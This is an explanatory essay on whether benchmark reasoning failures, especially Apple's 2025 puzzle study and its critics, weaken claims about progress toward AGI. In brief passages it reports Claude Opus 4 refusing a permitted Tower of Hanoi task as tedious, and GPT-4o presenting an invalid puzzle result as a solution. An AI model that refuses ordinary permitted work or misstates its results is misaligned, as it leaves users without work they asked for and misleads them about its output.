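# Whether reasoning failures on benchmarks temper or inflate claims about progress toward artificial general intelligence

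## What is a reasoning failure, and what is a claim about progress toward AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made building it a corporate mission, but researchers have never agreed on a test for whether an AI has reached it. Instead, they use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Sometimes a leading model does badly on a benchmark that seems to require reasoning, often one that ordinary people find easy. Researchers publish the result, and people argue about how far off AGI must be.

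Such results are called reasoning failures. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the term so broadly that even a plain factual error can count. Its three categories of failure are more useful than its definition. Fundamental failures come from the way language models are built and appear across many kinds of task. Domain-specific limitations affect one kind of task, such as judging what another person believes. Robustness failures occur when a model answers a question correctly and then gets it wrong after a trivial rewording.

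### How a benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, is a good example of how a benchmark works. It has 500 problems, each from a resolved bug report or request in one of 12 open-source software projects. The model gets the text of the report or request and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It passes a problem only if the changed code passes every one of a set of hidden tests, and its score is the percentage of problems it passes.

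Readers can't tell from a percentage alone why a model failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, either in the hidden tests or in the task description. One problem required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Anyone who saw only the scores would have attributed those failures to the model.

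The same audit found an error in the other direction. For certain problems, every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem statement word for word. This is training-data contamination, which means that the text a model learned from included a test's questions or answers. OpenAI compares it to showing students an exam in advance. The company stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

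Even a clean test may measure something other than the ability it is named for. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to language models, arguing that a test of an abstract ability such as reasoning needs evidence that its tasks capture that ability. A long puzzle, for example, might measure reasoning, but it might also measure the ability to copy out thousands of lines without a mistake.

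### Reasoning models and reasoning cliffs

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and invented a justification for each line of the riddle. A reasoning model considered a pencil, a candle and coffee beans, checked them against the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

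Generating text takes computing time, so testers set a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may produce on one task.

Puzzles are useful for testing reasoning models because researchers can make them harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used puzzles like this instead of school mathematics partly to avoid contamination. The table below gives results for an imaginary model.

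| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 14 | 16,383 | 0% |

This is a reasoning cliff, where accuracy stays high at first and then drops to almost nothing when a few more disks are added. One possible explanation is that the model never understood the puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea, hypothesizing that accuracy should decline gradually as the puzzle grows if a model follows an algorithm, but collapse abruptly if it matches patterns from memory.

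The table is a reason to be careful with that inference. The imaginary model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, at every puzzle size, and one wrong move ruins the attempt. Its chance of success is therefore 0.999 raised to the power of the number of moves. It uses the same method for 12 disks as for 8, but has about sixteen times as many chances to make a mistake. A careful person with the same error rate, and no opportunity to check their work, would start failing at the same puzzle size. A researcher has to look at the individual moves as well as the final score to tell a consistent but fallible method from no method at all, and *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits* also recommends looking at both.

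A token budget can by itself cause a sudden drop in accuracy as puzzles get larger. If each move takes five tokens to write, the solution to the 14-disk Tower of Hanoi needs about 82,000 tokens. A model limited to 64,000 tokens, the maximum in the Apple experiments, would run out before finishing, even if every move it wrote was correct.

The harness matters at least as much. This is the software that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and which tools it has during a test. (The *International AI Safety Report* calls much the same thing "scaffolding".) The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With a harness that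 also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long conversations, it scored 98.6%, and 99.9% at a lower effort setting. The foundation treats both kinds of score as legitimate. The plain harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models, and the richer one better shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement, which researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, count a benchmark as saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 met this criterion. They use "stagnation" for cases where the best models score close together but well below the ceiling. On past benchmarks, a new kind of model has sometimes pulled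 ahead of the others, so stagnation is not necessarily a lasting limit, though it can look like one.

### Two definitions of AGI

Whether any of these results counts for or against AGI depends on what "AGI" means. OpenAI and the ARC Prize Foundation define it quite differently.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what systems can already do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ARC Prize Foundation reserves the term for a system that can learn any skill a person can, and just as efficiently.

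A model might keep a company's books better than its accountants do, yet be unable to pick up an unfamiliar card game that a ten-year-old learns in five minutes. That failure alone would mean it is not AGI by the foundation's definition, because one counterexample refutes a claim about *any* skill. It may well still be AGI by OpenAI's definition, since hardly anyone earns a living by learning card games and a claim about *most* work can hold despite hundreds of counterexamples.

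ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* grants that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at a known task with enough training data. A high score then reflects that training and hides how poorly the system might handle anything new. This is a good argument about intelligence, but it is less persuasive to somebody who wants to know whether AI will take over their job, since a system trained this way does the work just as well.

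ARC Prize (2025) defines AGI as having arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This definition is awkward because the date then depends partly on how inventive the testers are.

OpenAI's definition of AGI has been less stable in practice than in its charter. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the charter's wording unchanged since at least March 2019. But OpenAI's contract with Microsoft said Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, and The Information reported that the contract tied AGI to the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the two companies assigned a panel of experts to verify AGI, and in April 2026 they appear to have dropped the AGI clause. That month Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission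 of making AGI benefit everyone without defining it.

The disagreement became public in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. The foundation called the model's score a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, arguing that the test's small, rule-bound worlds lack the open-endedness of the real one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected the announcement to the charter's definition.

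A puzzle score cannot settle a claim about AGI under OpenAI's definition. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that systems often do better in controlled tests than in practical use. It also calls their abilities "jagged", because the same system can excel at a very hard benchmark and fail at something basic. Spectacular successes and failures on puzzles therefore need equal caution.

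### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about reasoning failures go wrong most often when somebody takes evidence for one claim and uses it for another. At least four are in play:

1. what today's models can do;
2. whether the present kind of model can lead to AGI at all, given more data, computing power and training;
3. when AGI will arrive, which forecasters give as a date or as a probability by a date;
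4. what companies, researchers and journalists tell the public.

The imaginary model's 2% success rate at 12 disks bears on what today's models can do. Without a way to check its work, this one cannot be trusted with four thousand steps in a row. (A real company would want to know that before letting it loose on a long task.)

The same result doesn't settle whether the present kind of model can lead to AGI. If the model's reliability rose from 99.9% to 99.99% per move, with no new idea in its design, it would solve the 12-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. The result also doesn't show when AGI might arrive, because a single test doesn't measure how fast reliability is improving. It affects what the public hears only if someone publicises it.

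A failure can be evidence about the present kind of model, not just the model tested, if it persists through several generations or if researchers trace it to a part of the design that all these models share. Song and colleagues think they have found such failures. For example, they attribute the models' limited working memory partly to the way the attention mechanism spreads its focus on complex tasks. They may be right, but some of the studies they review tested models as old as GPT-4, and if a weakness disappears in a successor with the same design, it wasn't intrinsic to that design.

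Even a real limit on the present kind of model would not determine when AGI will arrive. In *A North Star for AGI*, ARC Prize says it believes AGI requires more than scaling up existing models. Someone could agree and still expect AGI soon because they think researchers are about to find the missing idea.

### What a result justifies and what it causes

Whether reasoning failures temper claims about AGI involves two questions. The first is whether a failure should lower a careful person's confidence, and the second is whether it actually leads people to make weaker claims. Checking the test, the harness and the budget helps a great deal with the first question. The second instead requires a record of forecasts, announcements and opinions from before and after the result.

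The two answers can differ widely. The SWE-bench problem with the unmentioned function name justified no conclusion about any model's ability, but it still lowered published scores. ARC-AGI-3 is the opposite case. Its designers built it to expose what AI still lacked, and they warned when they released it that a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, later listed a near-perfect score among the model's achievements.

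## What did Apple's 2025 study of reasoning models find, and did it hold up?

In June 2025, Shojaee and five colleagues at Apple reported that leading reasoning models solved no puzzles above a certain size, even with much of their token budget left. Critics replied within the month that the test was at fault, and in the long argument that followed, both sides had to publish corrections.

The researchers had turned to puzzles after seeing confusing results on a mathematics competition. Reasoning models did worse on the 2025 AIME, a contest for American high-school students, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. The 2024 questions may have been in the models' training data.

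### How the test worked

The study used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty space between them, and the player must swap the two colors. Checkers only move forward, sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other color. The shortest solution takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a target order, moving only the top block of a stack.

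In the River Crossing puzzle, *N* actors and their *N* agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present, because the agents are afraid of losing clients. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people in larger puzzles.

The researchers mainly compared similar models with and without long chains of reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run either way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek offers R1, which reasons, and V3, which doesn't. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only for its final scores, because OpenAI hides that model's reasoning. Each model attempted each puzzle 25 times at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and no model could run code. A program checked the proposed moves in order and recorded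 the first illegal one. Solutions could be longer than necessary, but one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

With only 25 attempts, the score of a model that succeeds half the time can easily be off by 20 percentage points, and even a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of about 11%. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, rightly object that the study reports averages without margins of error. This is a problem for modest gaps between models, but it matters much less for the main finding, because scores stayed at zero as the puzzles kept growing.

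### What the models did

On the smallest puzzles, models without a reasoning chain did as well as or better than their reasoning counterparts, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, so reasoning only delayed the collapse. The pattern held when the researchers gave both models in each pair the same total number of tokens, let them make several attempts, and counted a success if any attempt was right.

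The models collapsed at very different solution lengths depending on the puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks (127 and 255 moves). In Checker Jumping they collapsed by four checkers a side (24 moves), and in River Crossing mostly at three pairs (11 moves). Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) almost every time.

As the puzzles got harder, the models' reasoning chains also got longer until close to the collapse, then got shorter even though the puzzles required more work. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a "fundamental" limit on how reasoning models scale. That seems too strong, because the drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a limit that varies this much between models of the same kind could easily be a habit learned in training. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned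 to stop when success was unlikely, much as a sensible person would refuse to plan thousands of moves in their head. There isn't much direct evidence for either explanation.

Surprisingly, giving the models the standard recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. They only had to carry it out, but their accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Critics replied that the models already knew this procedure, so a reminder would add nothing. The researchers then repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real gain.

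The second test is weaker than it sounds because the procedure the models received for Checker Jumping is a brute-force search, which tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends. Anyone who follows it by hand still has to do all the searching. The Hanoi result is stronger, and it suggests these models had trouble carrying out a method they already had.

### Did the models run out of room?

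Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models failed at Tower of Hanoi because of the limit on output length. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) An early version of this comment assumed that a model rewrites the complete list of moves at every step of its reasoning. Under that assumption, the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, and a model reaches a 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, almost exactly where the models began to fail.

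Readers pointed out that models don't work like this. On large puzzles, they go straight to the list of moves and write it once. The corrected version of the comment counts about ten tokens per move for a single list, which greatly changes the estimate.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
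| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

At 13 disks, any model must fail because the list of moves exceeds the token limit. At 12 the list fits, but only just if the model has already used 20,000 tokens on reasoning. At eight disks, a model could write the list 25 times within the limit, so length can't explain a failure there. Lawsen now accepts that most of the models collapsed well before the limit.

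The corrected comment argues instead that models cut long answers short by choice. In one informal replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". No doubt this happened sometimes, but it doesn't explain the illegal moves that Apple's program found, because a shortened answer is a list of correct moves that ends too soon. Shojaee and colleagues added a reply to critics in a revised version of the study, reporting that the first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40. They also removed every Hanoi result above 12 disks, which was the right response to the valid part of the objection.

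Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each new request starting from the position it had reached, so no single answer was long. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

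They also had two copies of the model take turns, which worked worse, with trouble starting at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. In the single-model version, the number of tokens per request rose with difficulty and then fell, so the drop in effort that Apple reported also appeared in another company's model.

### Did small mistakes add up?

Letting models answer in installments doesn't rule out every innocent explanation for their failures, because all 255 moves still have to be right. The imaginary model with 99.9% accuracy per move saw its success rate collapse although its skill never changed, and the same could happen to a real model. Khan and colleagues raise this objection and point out that Apple's researchers never compared their results with the curve that a constant error rate would produce.

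A fixed error rate per move does not fit all of Apple's Tower of Hanoi results. A model that errs on 2% of moves would make its first mistake at move 50 on average, which is roughly where the eight-disk attempts went wrong. It would finish the eight-disk puzzle about 0.6% of the time, which also fits. But it would finish the five-disk puzzle only 53% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so almost every time. So either mistakes became more likely as the list of moves got longer, or they were more likely in bigger puzzles from the start.

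Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which suggests that the size of the puzzle affected how soon it failed. This is surprising because the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire solution for ten, since the ten smallest disks have to be moved out of the way first. A model that was reliably following the recursive procedure would write the same first 1,023 moves in both cases, and its chance of making a mistake at any given one of those moves would be the same.

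The evidence for this is weak, though. The position of the first mistake varies a lot between attempts. With an error rate of 1% per move, the first mistake comes at move 100 on average, but 39% of attempts go wrong before move 50. The researchers write that the reversal happens "sometimes". The ten-disk attempts also got further than the eight-disk ones, which might mean that the models were inconsistent, as Apple's researchers think, or just that averages over 25 attempts are noisy. A few hundred attempts at each size would probably settle it.

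The researchers also tested whether randomness caused the failures. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, but at a "temperature" of zero it always picks the likeliest one. At temperature zero, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% of attempts with random picks. Randomness was therefore not the cause, and even helped a little. The accumulated-error objection still stands, because the likeliest token can also be wrong, and the model has hundreds of chances to make a mistake in a long list of moves.

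Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed an experiment to isolate errors in carrying out a plan. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total of their numbers. The models didn't have to work out a plan or recall anything from training. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 steps fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

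Accuracy on individual steps fell as well, partly because earlier errors made new ones more likely. The researchers showed this by putting wrong totals in the record of earlier steps. Reasoning models were not affected in this way. In a test where models had to add up many words in a single answer, DeepSeek-V3 without a reasoning chain couldn't manage four steps, while R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

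Sinha and colleagues conclude that Apple mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They are right that execution is hard in itself, and their results show that models were quickly getting better at it. But a tendency to copy earlier mistakes can't explain a model's first mistake, which is what Apple measured, and reasoning models didn't show that tendency anyway. The two groups also define reasoning differently, though the difference matters little to someone who wants a model to do a job with 255 steps. Apple's researchers count the faithful execution of steps as part of reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues treat it as a separate skill.

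They might care a great deal about small improvements, however. If a model's accuracy per step is *p* and it never corrects itself, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without an error. That is 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy and 6,931 at 99.99%. In the Tower of Hanoi, this improvement would raise the largest puzzle the model could solve at least half the time from nine disks to 12.

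### The puzzles with no solution

Apple's study made a clear error in its River Crossing test by including puzzles that have no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, a three-seat boat can get at most five pairs across the river. The study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, and scored every attempt as a failure, including any in which a model correctly answered that there was no solution. This was the most serious charge in Lawsen's comment, and it was justified.

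In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles, explaining that from six pairs on, the boat needs four seats, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure". This is a roundabout way to admit the mistake, but they are right that it barely weakens their case, because the models had already mostly collapsed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves, which fit easily within any token budget. Rare slips can't explain the collapse either, since a model that failed 95% of 11-move attempts would have to get about one move in four wrong.

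One such failure appears in a published reasoning chain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was working on just two pairs. The model rejected legal moves because it misapplied the rule about agents, then accepted a crossing that left an actor with the wrong agent, and finally concluded that nobody had broken the rule. The instructions had included a correct solution for two pairs as an example of the format.

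Apple's researchers suspect that the models saw few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. This explains little about the failures at three pairs, since three pairs with a two-seat boat is the classic version of the riddle, usually told about jealous husbands.

Other 2025 models did better. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, it had little trouble with any of the two-seat ones, which can have at most three pairs. Apple had found a weakness in particular models that reasoning models in general didn't share.

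Gemini 2.5 Pro even solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, but four seats make the puzzle easy even at that size. Two pairs can row over and one pair can row back, repeatedly, with every actor staying with their agent throughout. The model had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where it had to find one of few solutions.

Still, the simple routine for 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, not many fewer than the 255 moves for an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, where the same model failed consistently. The number of moves therefore can't be all that matters. Repeating a fixed routine seems to be much easier for a model than keeping exact track of which disk is where.

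Lawsen also found a smaller flaw in Blocks World. The original instructions asked for the *minimum* sequence of moves, but Apple's program accepted any valid sequence. Finding the minimum is far harder, and no fast method is known for large puzzles, so a model that followed the instructions may have wasted effort on it. The prompt in the revised study no longer includes the word "minimum".

### Letting models write code

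Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, while the full list of moves would have taken about 328,000. Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm statistics. The test also shows only that the models knew the method, whereas the models in Apple's study failed even when they were given it.

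Khan and colleagues, three Pfizer employees writing in a personal capacity, let models run code to solve River Crossing puzzles. Without code, OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve the puzzle with five pairs and three seats, and sometimes declared such puzzles "logically impossible". With code it solved them, and so did the older GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. Both typically wrote a program that searched through the possible crossings.

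The two models differed on 20 pairs with a four-seat boat, where an exhaustive search takes too long. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a bad plan and presented the invalid result as a solution. o4-mini also started with a bad plan, but it ran a simulation, found the fault and switched to a plan that worked. Khan and colleagues call the difference between working with and without tools an "agentic gap", and they believe that the sharp drop in accuracy Apple found was mostly due to the lack of tools.

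Their evidence comes from a handful of ChatGPT conversations, and the 20-pair puzzle is one of the easy four-seat ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a 100-pair version without code. The five-pair puzzle is better evidence for their case because it is hard, and Gemini failed it without code but solved it with code.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would have defeated the purpose, because programs that solve these puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so producing one is little evidence of an ability to reason. They compare the critics to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. This is a good answer for a study of what models can do unaided, but it's less useful to anyone who wants to know what AI systems can do in practice, where they can usually run code.

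They add that a model that can't reliably follow steps on its own can hardly write complex code or coordinate tools. This part of the reply now looks weaker. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different kind of puzzle. The model sees the first terms of a long logical formula and 32 rows of data, and must choose the next term from 220 possibilities. It has to work out what the known terms contribute to each row and cancel that contribution, so the work grows with the number of known terms.

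| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol without code | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Opus 4.8 without code | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Four of the six misses by GPT-5.6 Sol with code were server errors.) Both models collapse without tools, much as the models Apple tested did, and both avoid the collapse by writing code. They also need to be able to run that code. When Koplow and colleagues showed two smaller models a working program from the previous step but didn't let them execute anything, both scored below 1%.

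Accumulated errors could explain most of this collapse. About half of the known terms matter in any given row, so 127 terms require around 2,000 small checks across the 32 rows, and 15 terms require about 240. If a model got 99.83% of checks right and a single error made the answer wrong, it would succeed about 3% of the time with 127 terms and 66% with 15. The actual scores aren't far from these figures.

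### Retests on newer models

By the end of 2025, Apple's main observation still held. Reasoning models without tools collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi even at sizes where they had ample room to answer, and giving them the procedure didn't help. The three ranges of difficulty had attracted little criticism, and a second study had also found the drop in effort. The results for the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and for the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks had to be discarded. The claim that these findings revealed a fundamental barrier had much weaker support, and newer models were the obvious way to test it.

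*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reports the closest thing to a retest, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several newer models attempted nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's. In the Tower of Hanoi, every model solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 were still succeeding at level four. In Checker Jumping, several models failed as early as level two, and GPT-5 Pro got furthest. The results differed most from Apple's in River Crossing, where the models Apple tested had failed at 11 moves. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable at every level, while the weaker models still often collapsed.

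The better models therefore failed later, and on one puzzle they didn't fail at all, which is hard to reconcile with a barrier that all reasoning models share. The researchers see the remaining sudden drops in accuracy as a sign of brittle pattern matching. But their own formula for the chance of success gives a sudden drop even when the error rate is constant.

This retest also doesn't show how far the number of disks at which accuracy collapses on the Tower of Hanoi has moved since Apple's study, because it reports results only by difficulty level. It came out in April 2026, before the year's strongest models.

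## What did people conclude about AGI from the Apple study?

Neither the abstract nor the conclusion of the Apple study mentions AGI. Commentators linked the study to AGI within days, and journalists stated its claim about reasoning more strongly than the researchers had.

### From puzzle scores to headlines

Shojaee and colleagues measured accuracy on four puzzles and reported "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". They concluded that the whole approach, not only the models they had tested, "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In the limitations section that follows, they called their puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". They came closest to discussing AGI in the introduction, where they said that some researchers see reasoning models as significant steps toward more general AI.

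Journalists repeated the study's claim about barriers to reasoning but mostly left out its caveat that the puzzles represent a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. MacRumors' *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) described "fundamental limitations that suggest these systems aren't truly reasoning at all". BGR's headline, *Breakthrough Apple Study Shows Advanced Reasoning AI Doesn't Actually Reason At All*, made the claim without the word "suggest".

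BGR also mentioned AGI, describing it as AI that "can figure things out on its own when facing new challenges". Readers could easily infer that the study had tested for this and that the models had failed. But the Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles in the study, was not a new challenge, since it dates from 1883.

### Gary Marcus's argument

The person who did most to turn the study into an argument about AGI was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. He did so in a newsletter post, *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.)

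Marcus starts from an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks cope well with cases that resemble their training data but tend to break down on cases that don't. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he recalled that early networks would "systematically fail" when he tested them on odd numbers. In an experiment he published in 1999, seven-month-old babies could extrapolate in a way that the standard networks of the time could not.

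Many people hoped that reasoning models would overcome this weakness. Marcus cites Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who found that the steps a model writes down don't always match what it does, and that steps that look correct can end in a wrong answer. Marcus treats the Apple study as the final piece of evidence, because even reasoning models failed at a puzzle that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon solved by computer in 1957. If a billion-dollar system can't do that, he writes, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote".

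He also quotes a message from Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead researchers, who said of the models that "their process is not logical and intelligent". Mirzadeh was judging from the reasoning the models wrote out. His claim goes further than the study, which lists lack of access to the models' internals as a limitation.

Marcus's conclusion is narrower than his headline. He rejects the idea that LLMs lead directly to an AGI that could transform society for the good, but he thinks they will remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade. He doesn't dismiss neural networks in general, and he expects more from systems that combine them with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules, logic and code.

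Marcus's argument is weakest where it moves from the Tower of Hanoi to AGI. As he points out, the web is full of code that solves this puzzle, so it is an odd example of something outside a model's training data. He could reply that the bigger puzzles are unfamiliar because of their length. But then the failure might come from accumulated errors, which could become rarer as models improve.

Marcus concedes a weakness in the study, since many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. He answers that AGI should combine "human adaptiveness with computational brute force and reliability" rather than copy human limits, and says he wouldn't entrust global infrastructure to a system that can't do arithmetic.

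This is in effect a third definition of AGI, and it is stricter in one respect than OpenAI's or the ARC Prize Foundation's, since neither of those requires a machine to be as reliable as a calculator. A machine that matched the best human scientists at everything, but made occasional mistakes as they do, would not qualify. That standard is reasonable for software that runs a power grid, but it is a stranger requirement for general intelligence because no human would meet it.

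Marcus reports that well over 150,000 people read his post, and the Association for Computing Machinery reposted it. The Guardian ran an adaptation under a headline about billion-dollar AIs that "break down over puzzles a child can do". That comparison is unfair, at least on the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus says a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn the game, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk version, and its accuracy collapsed at a larger size that many adults also fail to solve.

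### His answers to seven objections

Critics replied quickly, and Marcus collected their objections in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

| Objection | Marcus's answer |
|---|---|
| People fail at long puzzles too. | We build machines to do what we can't, and calculators don't make arithmetical errors. |
| The answers were too long for the models to write. | That is partly true, but the models failed at eight disks, where the answer fits easily. |
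| An intern wrote the paper. | This attacks the person. The intern was a third-year doctoral student with five co-authors. |
| Bigger models might do better. | They might, but nobody can know in advance how big is big enough for a given problem. |
| The models can solve the puzzles with code. | In some cases they can, and code is symbolic, so this supports combining the two approaches. |
| Four puzzles are too few, and at least one is imperfect. | Dozens of earlier papers point the same way, and many more will follow. |
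| None of this is news. | Then why does anyone think these models are the "royal road to AGI"? |

The answers about length and the intern are right, but the list leaves out the most serious charge against the study, that some of its River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

Marcus's answer about bigger models is good advice for anyone buying AI, but it is less helpful as evidence about AGI. He writes that a model that succeeds with six disks gives "the illusion of mastery" and then collapses at eight, so customers have to test everything. He adds that when a bigger model does succeed, it may have been trained on that specific problem, and that outsiders can never know. If so, a later success counts for very little even though a failure counts against LLMs, and it's hard to see what result would change his mind.

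The complaint about model choice had some basis. Apple's researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and OpenAI's o3-mini, but Claude Opus 4 and the full o3 were available by the time the study spread in June. Marcus had seen one report that o3-pro, a still stronger version, could sometimes solve at least one of the puzzles. But a newer model did not guarantee success. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave Opus 4 the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, and it refused, calling the task "extremely tedious and error prone."

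### Attention and motives

Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog about language models, wrote in a 2025 post linking to Marcus's *Seven replies* that the study "got way more attention than it warranted". He added that its title had appealed to people who already considered LLMs overhyped junk. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* quotes a similar complaint from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that the "conclusions are being vastly overstated".

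Willison, who says he only skimmed the study, describes the models as running out of tokens, which can't explain the failures at eight disks. But his main point doesn't depend on that. He cares whether LLMs are useful once people understand their limits, not whether they lead to AGI, and he already found them useful. Marcus replied that some usefulness doesn't stop him from criticizing "rampant but misguided claims of imminent AGI". Both can be right, because a tool can be useful and still be far from AGI.

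Other critics suspected Apple's motives. The study appeared just before WWDC, the company's annual developer conference, and Apple had no leading AI model of its own. BGR mentioned sour grapes. Fudzilla's *Apple's AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) said the study arrived as Apple had to explain why it alone among the major technology companies "could not develop a working AI product".

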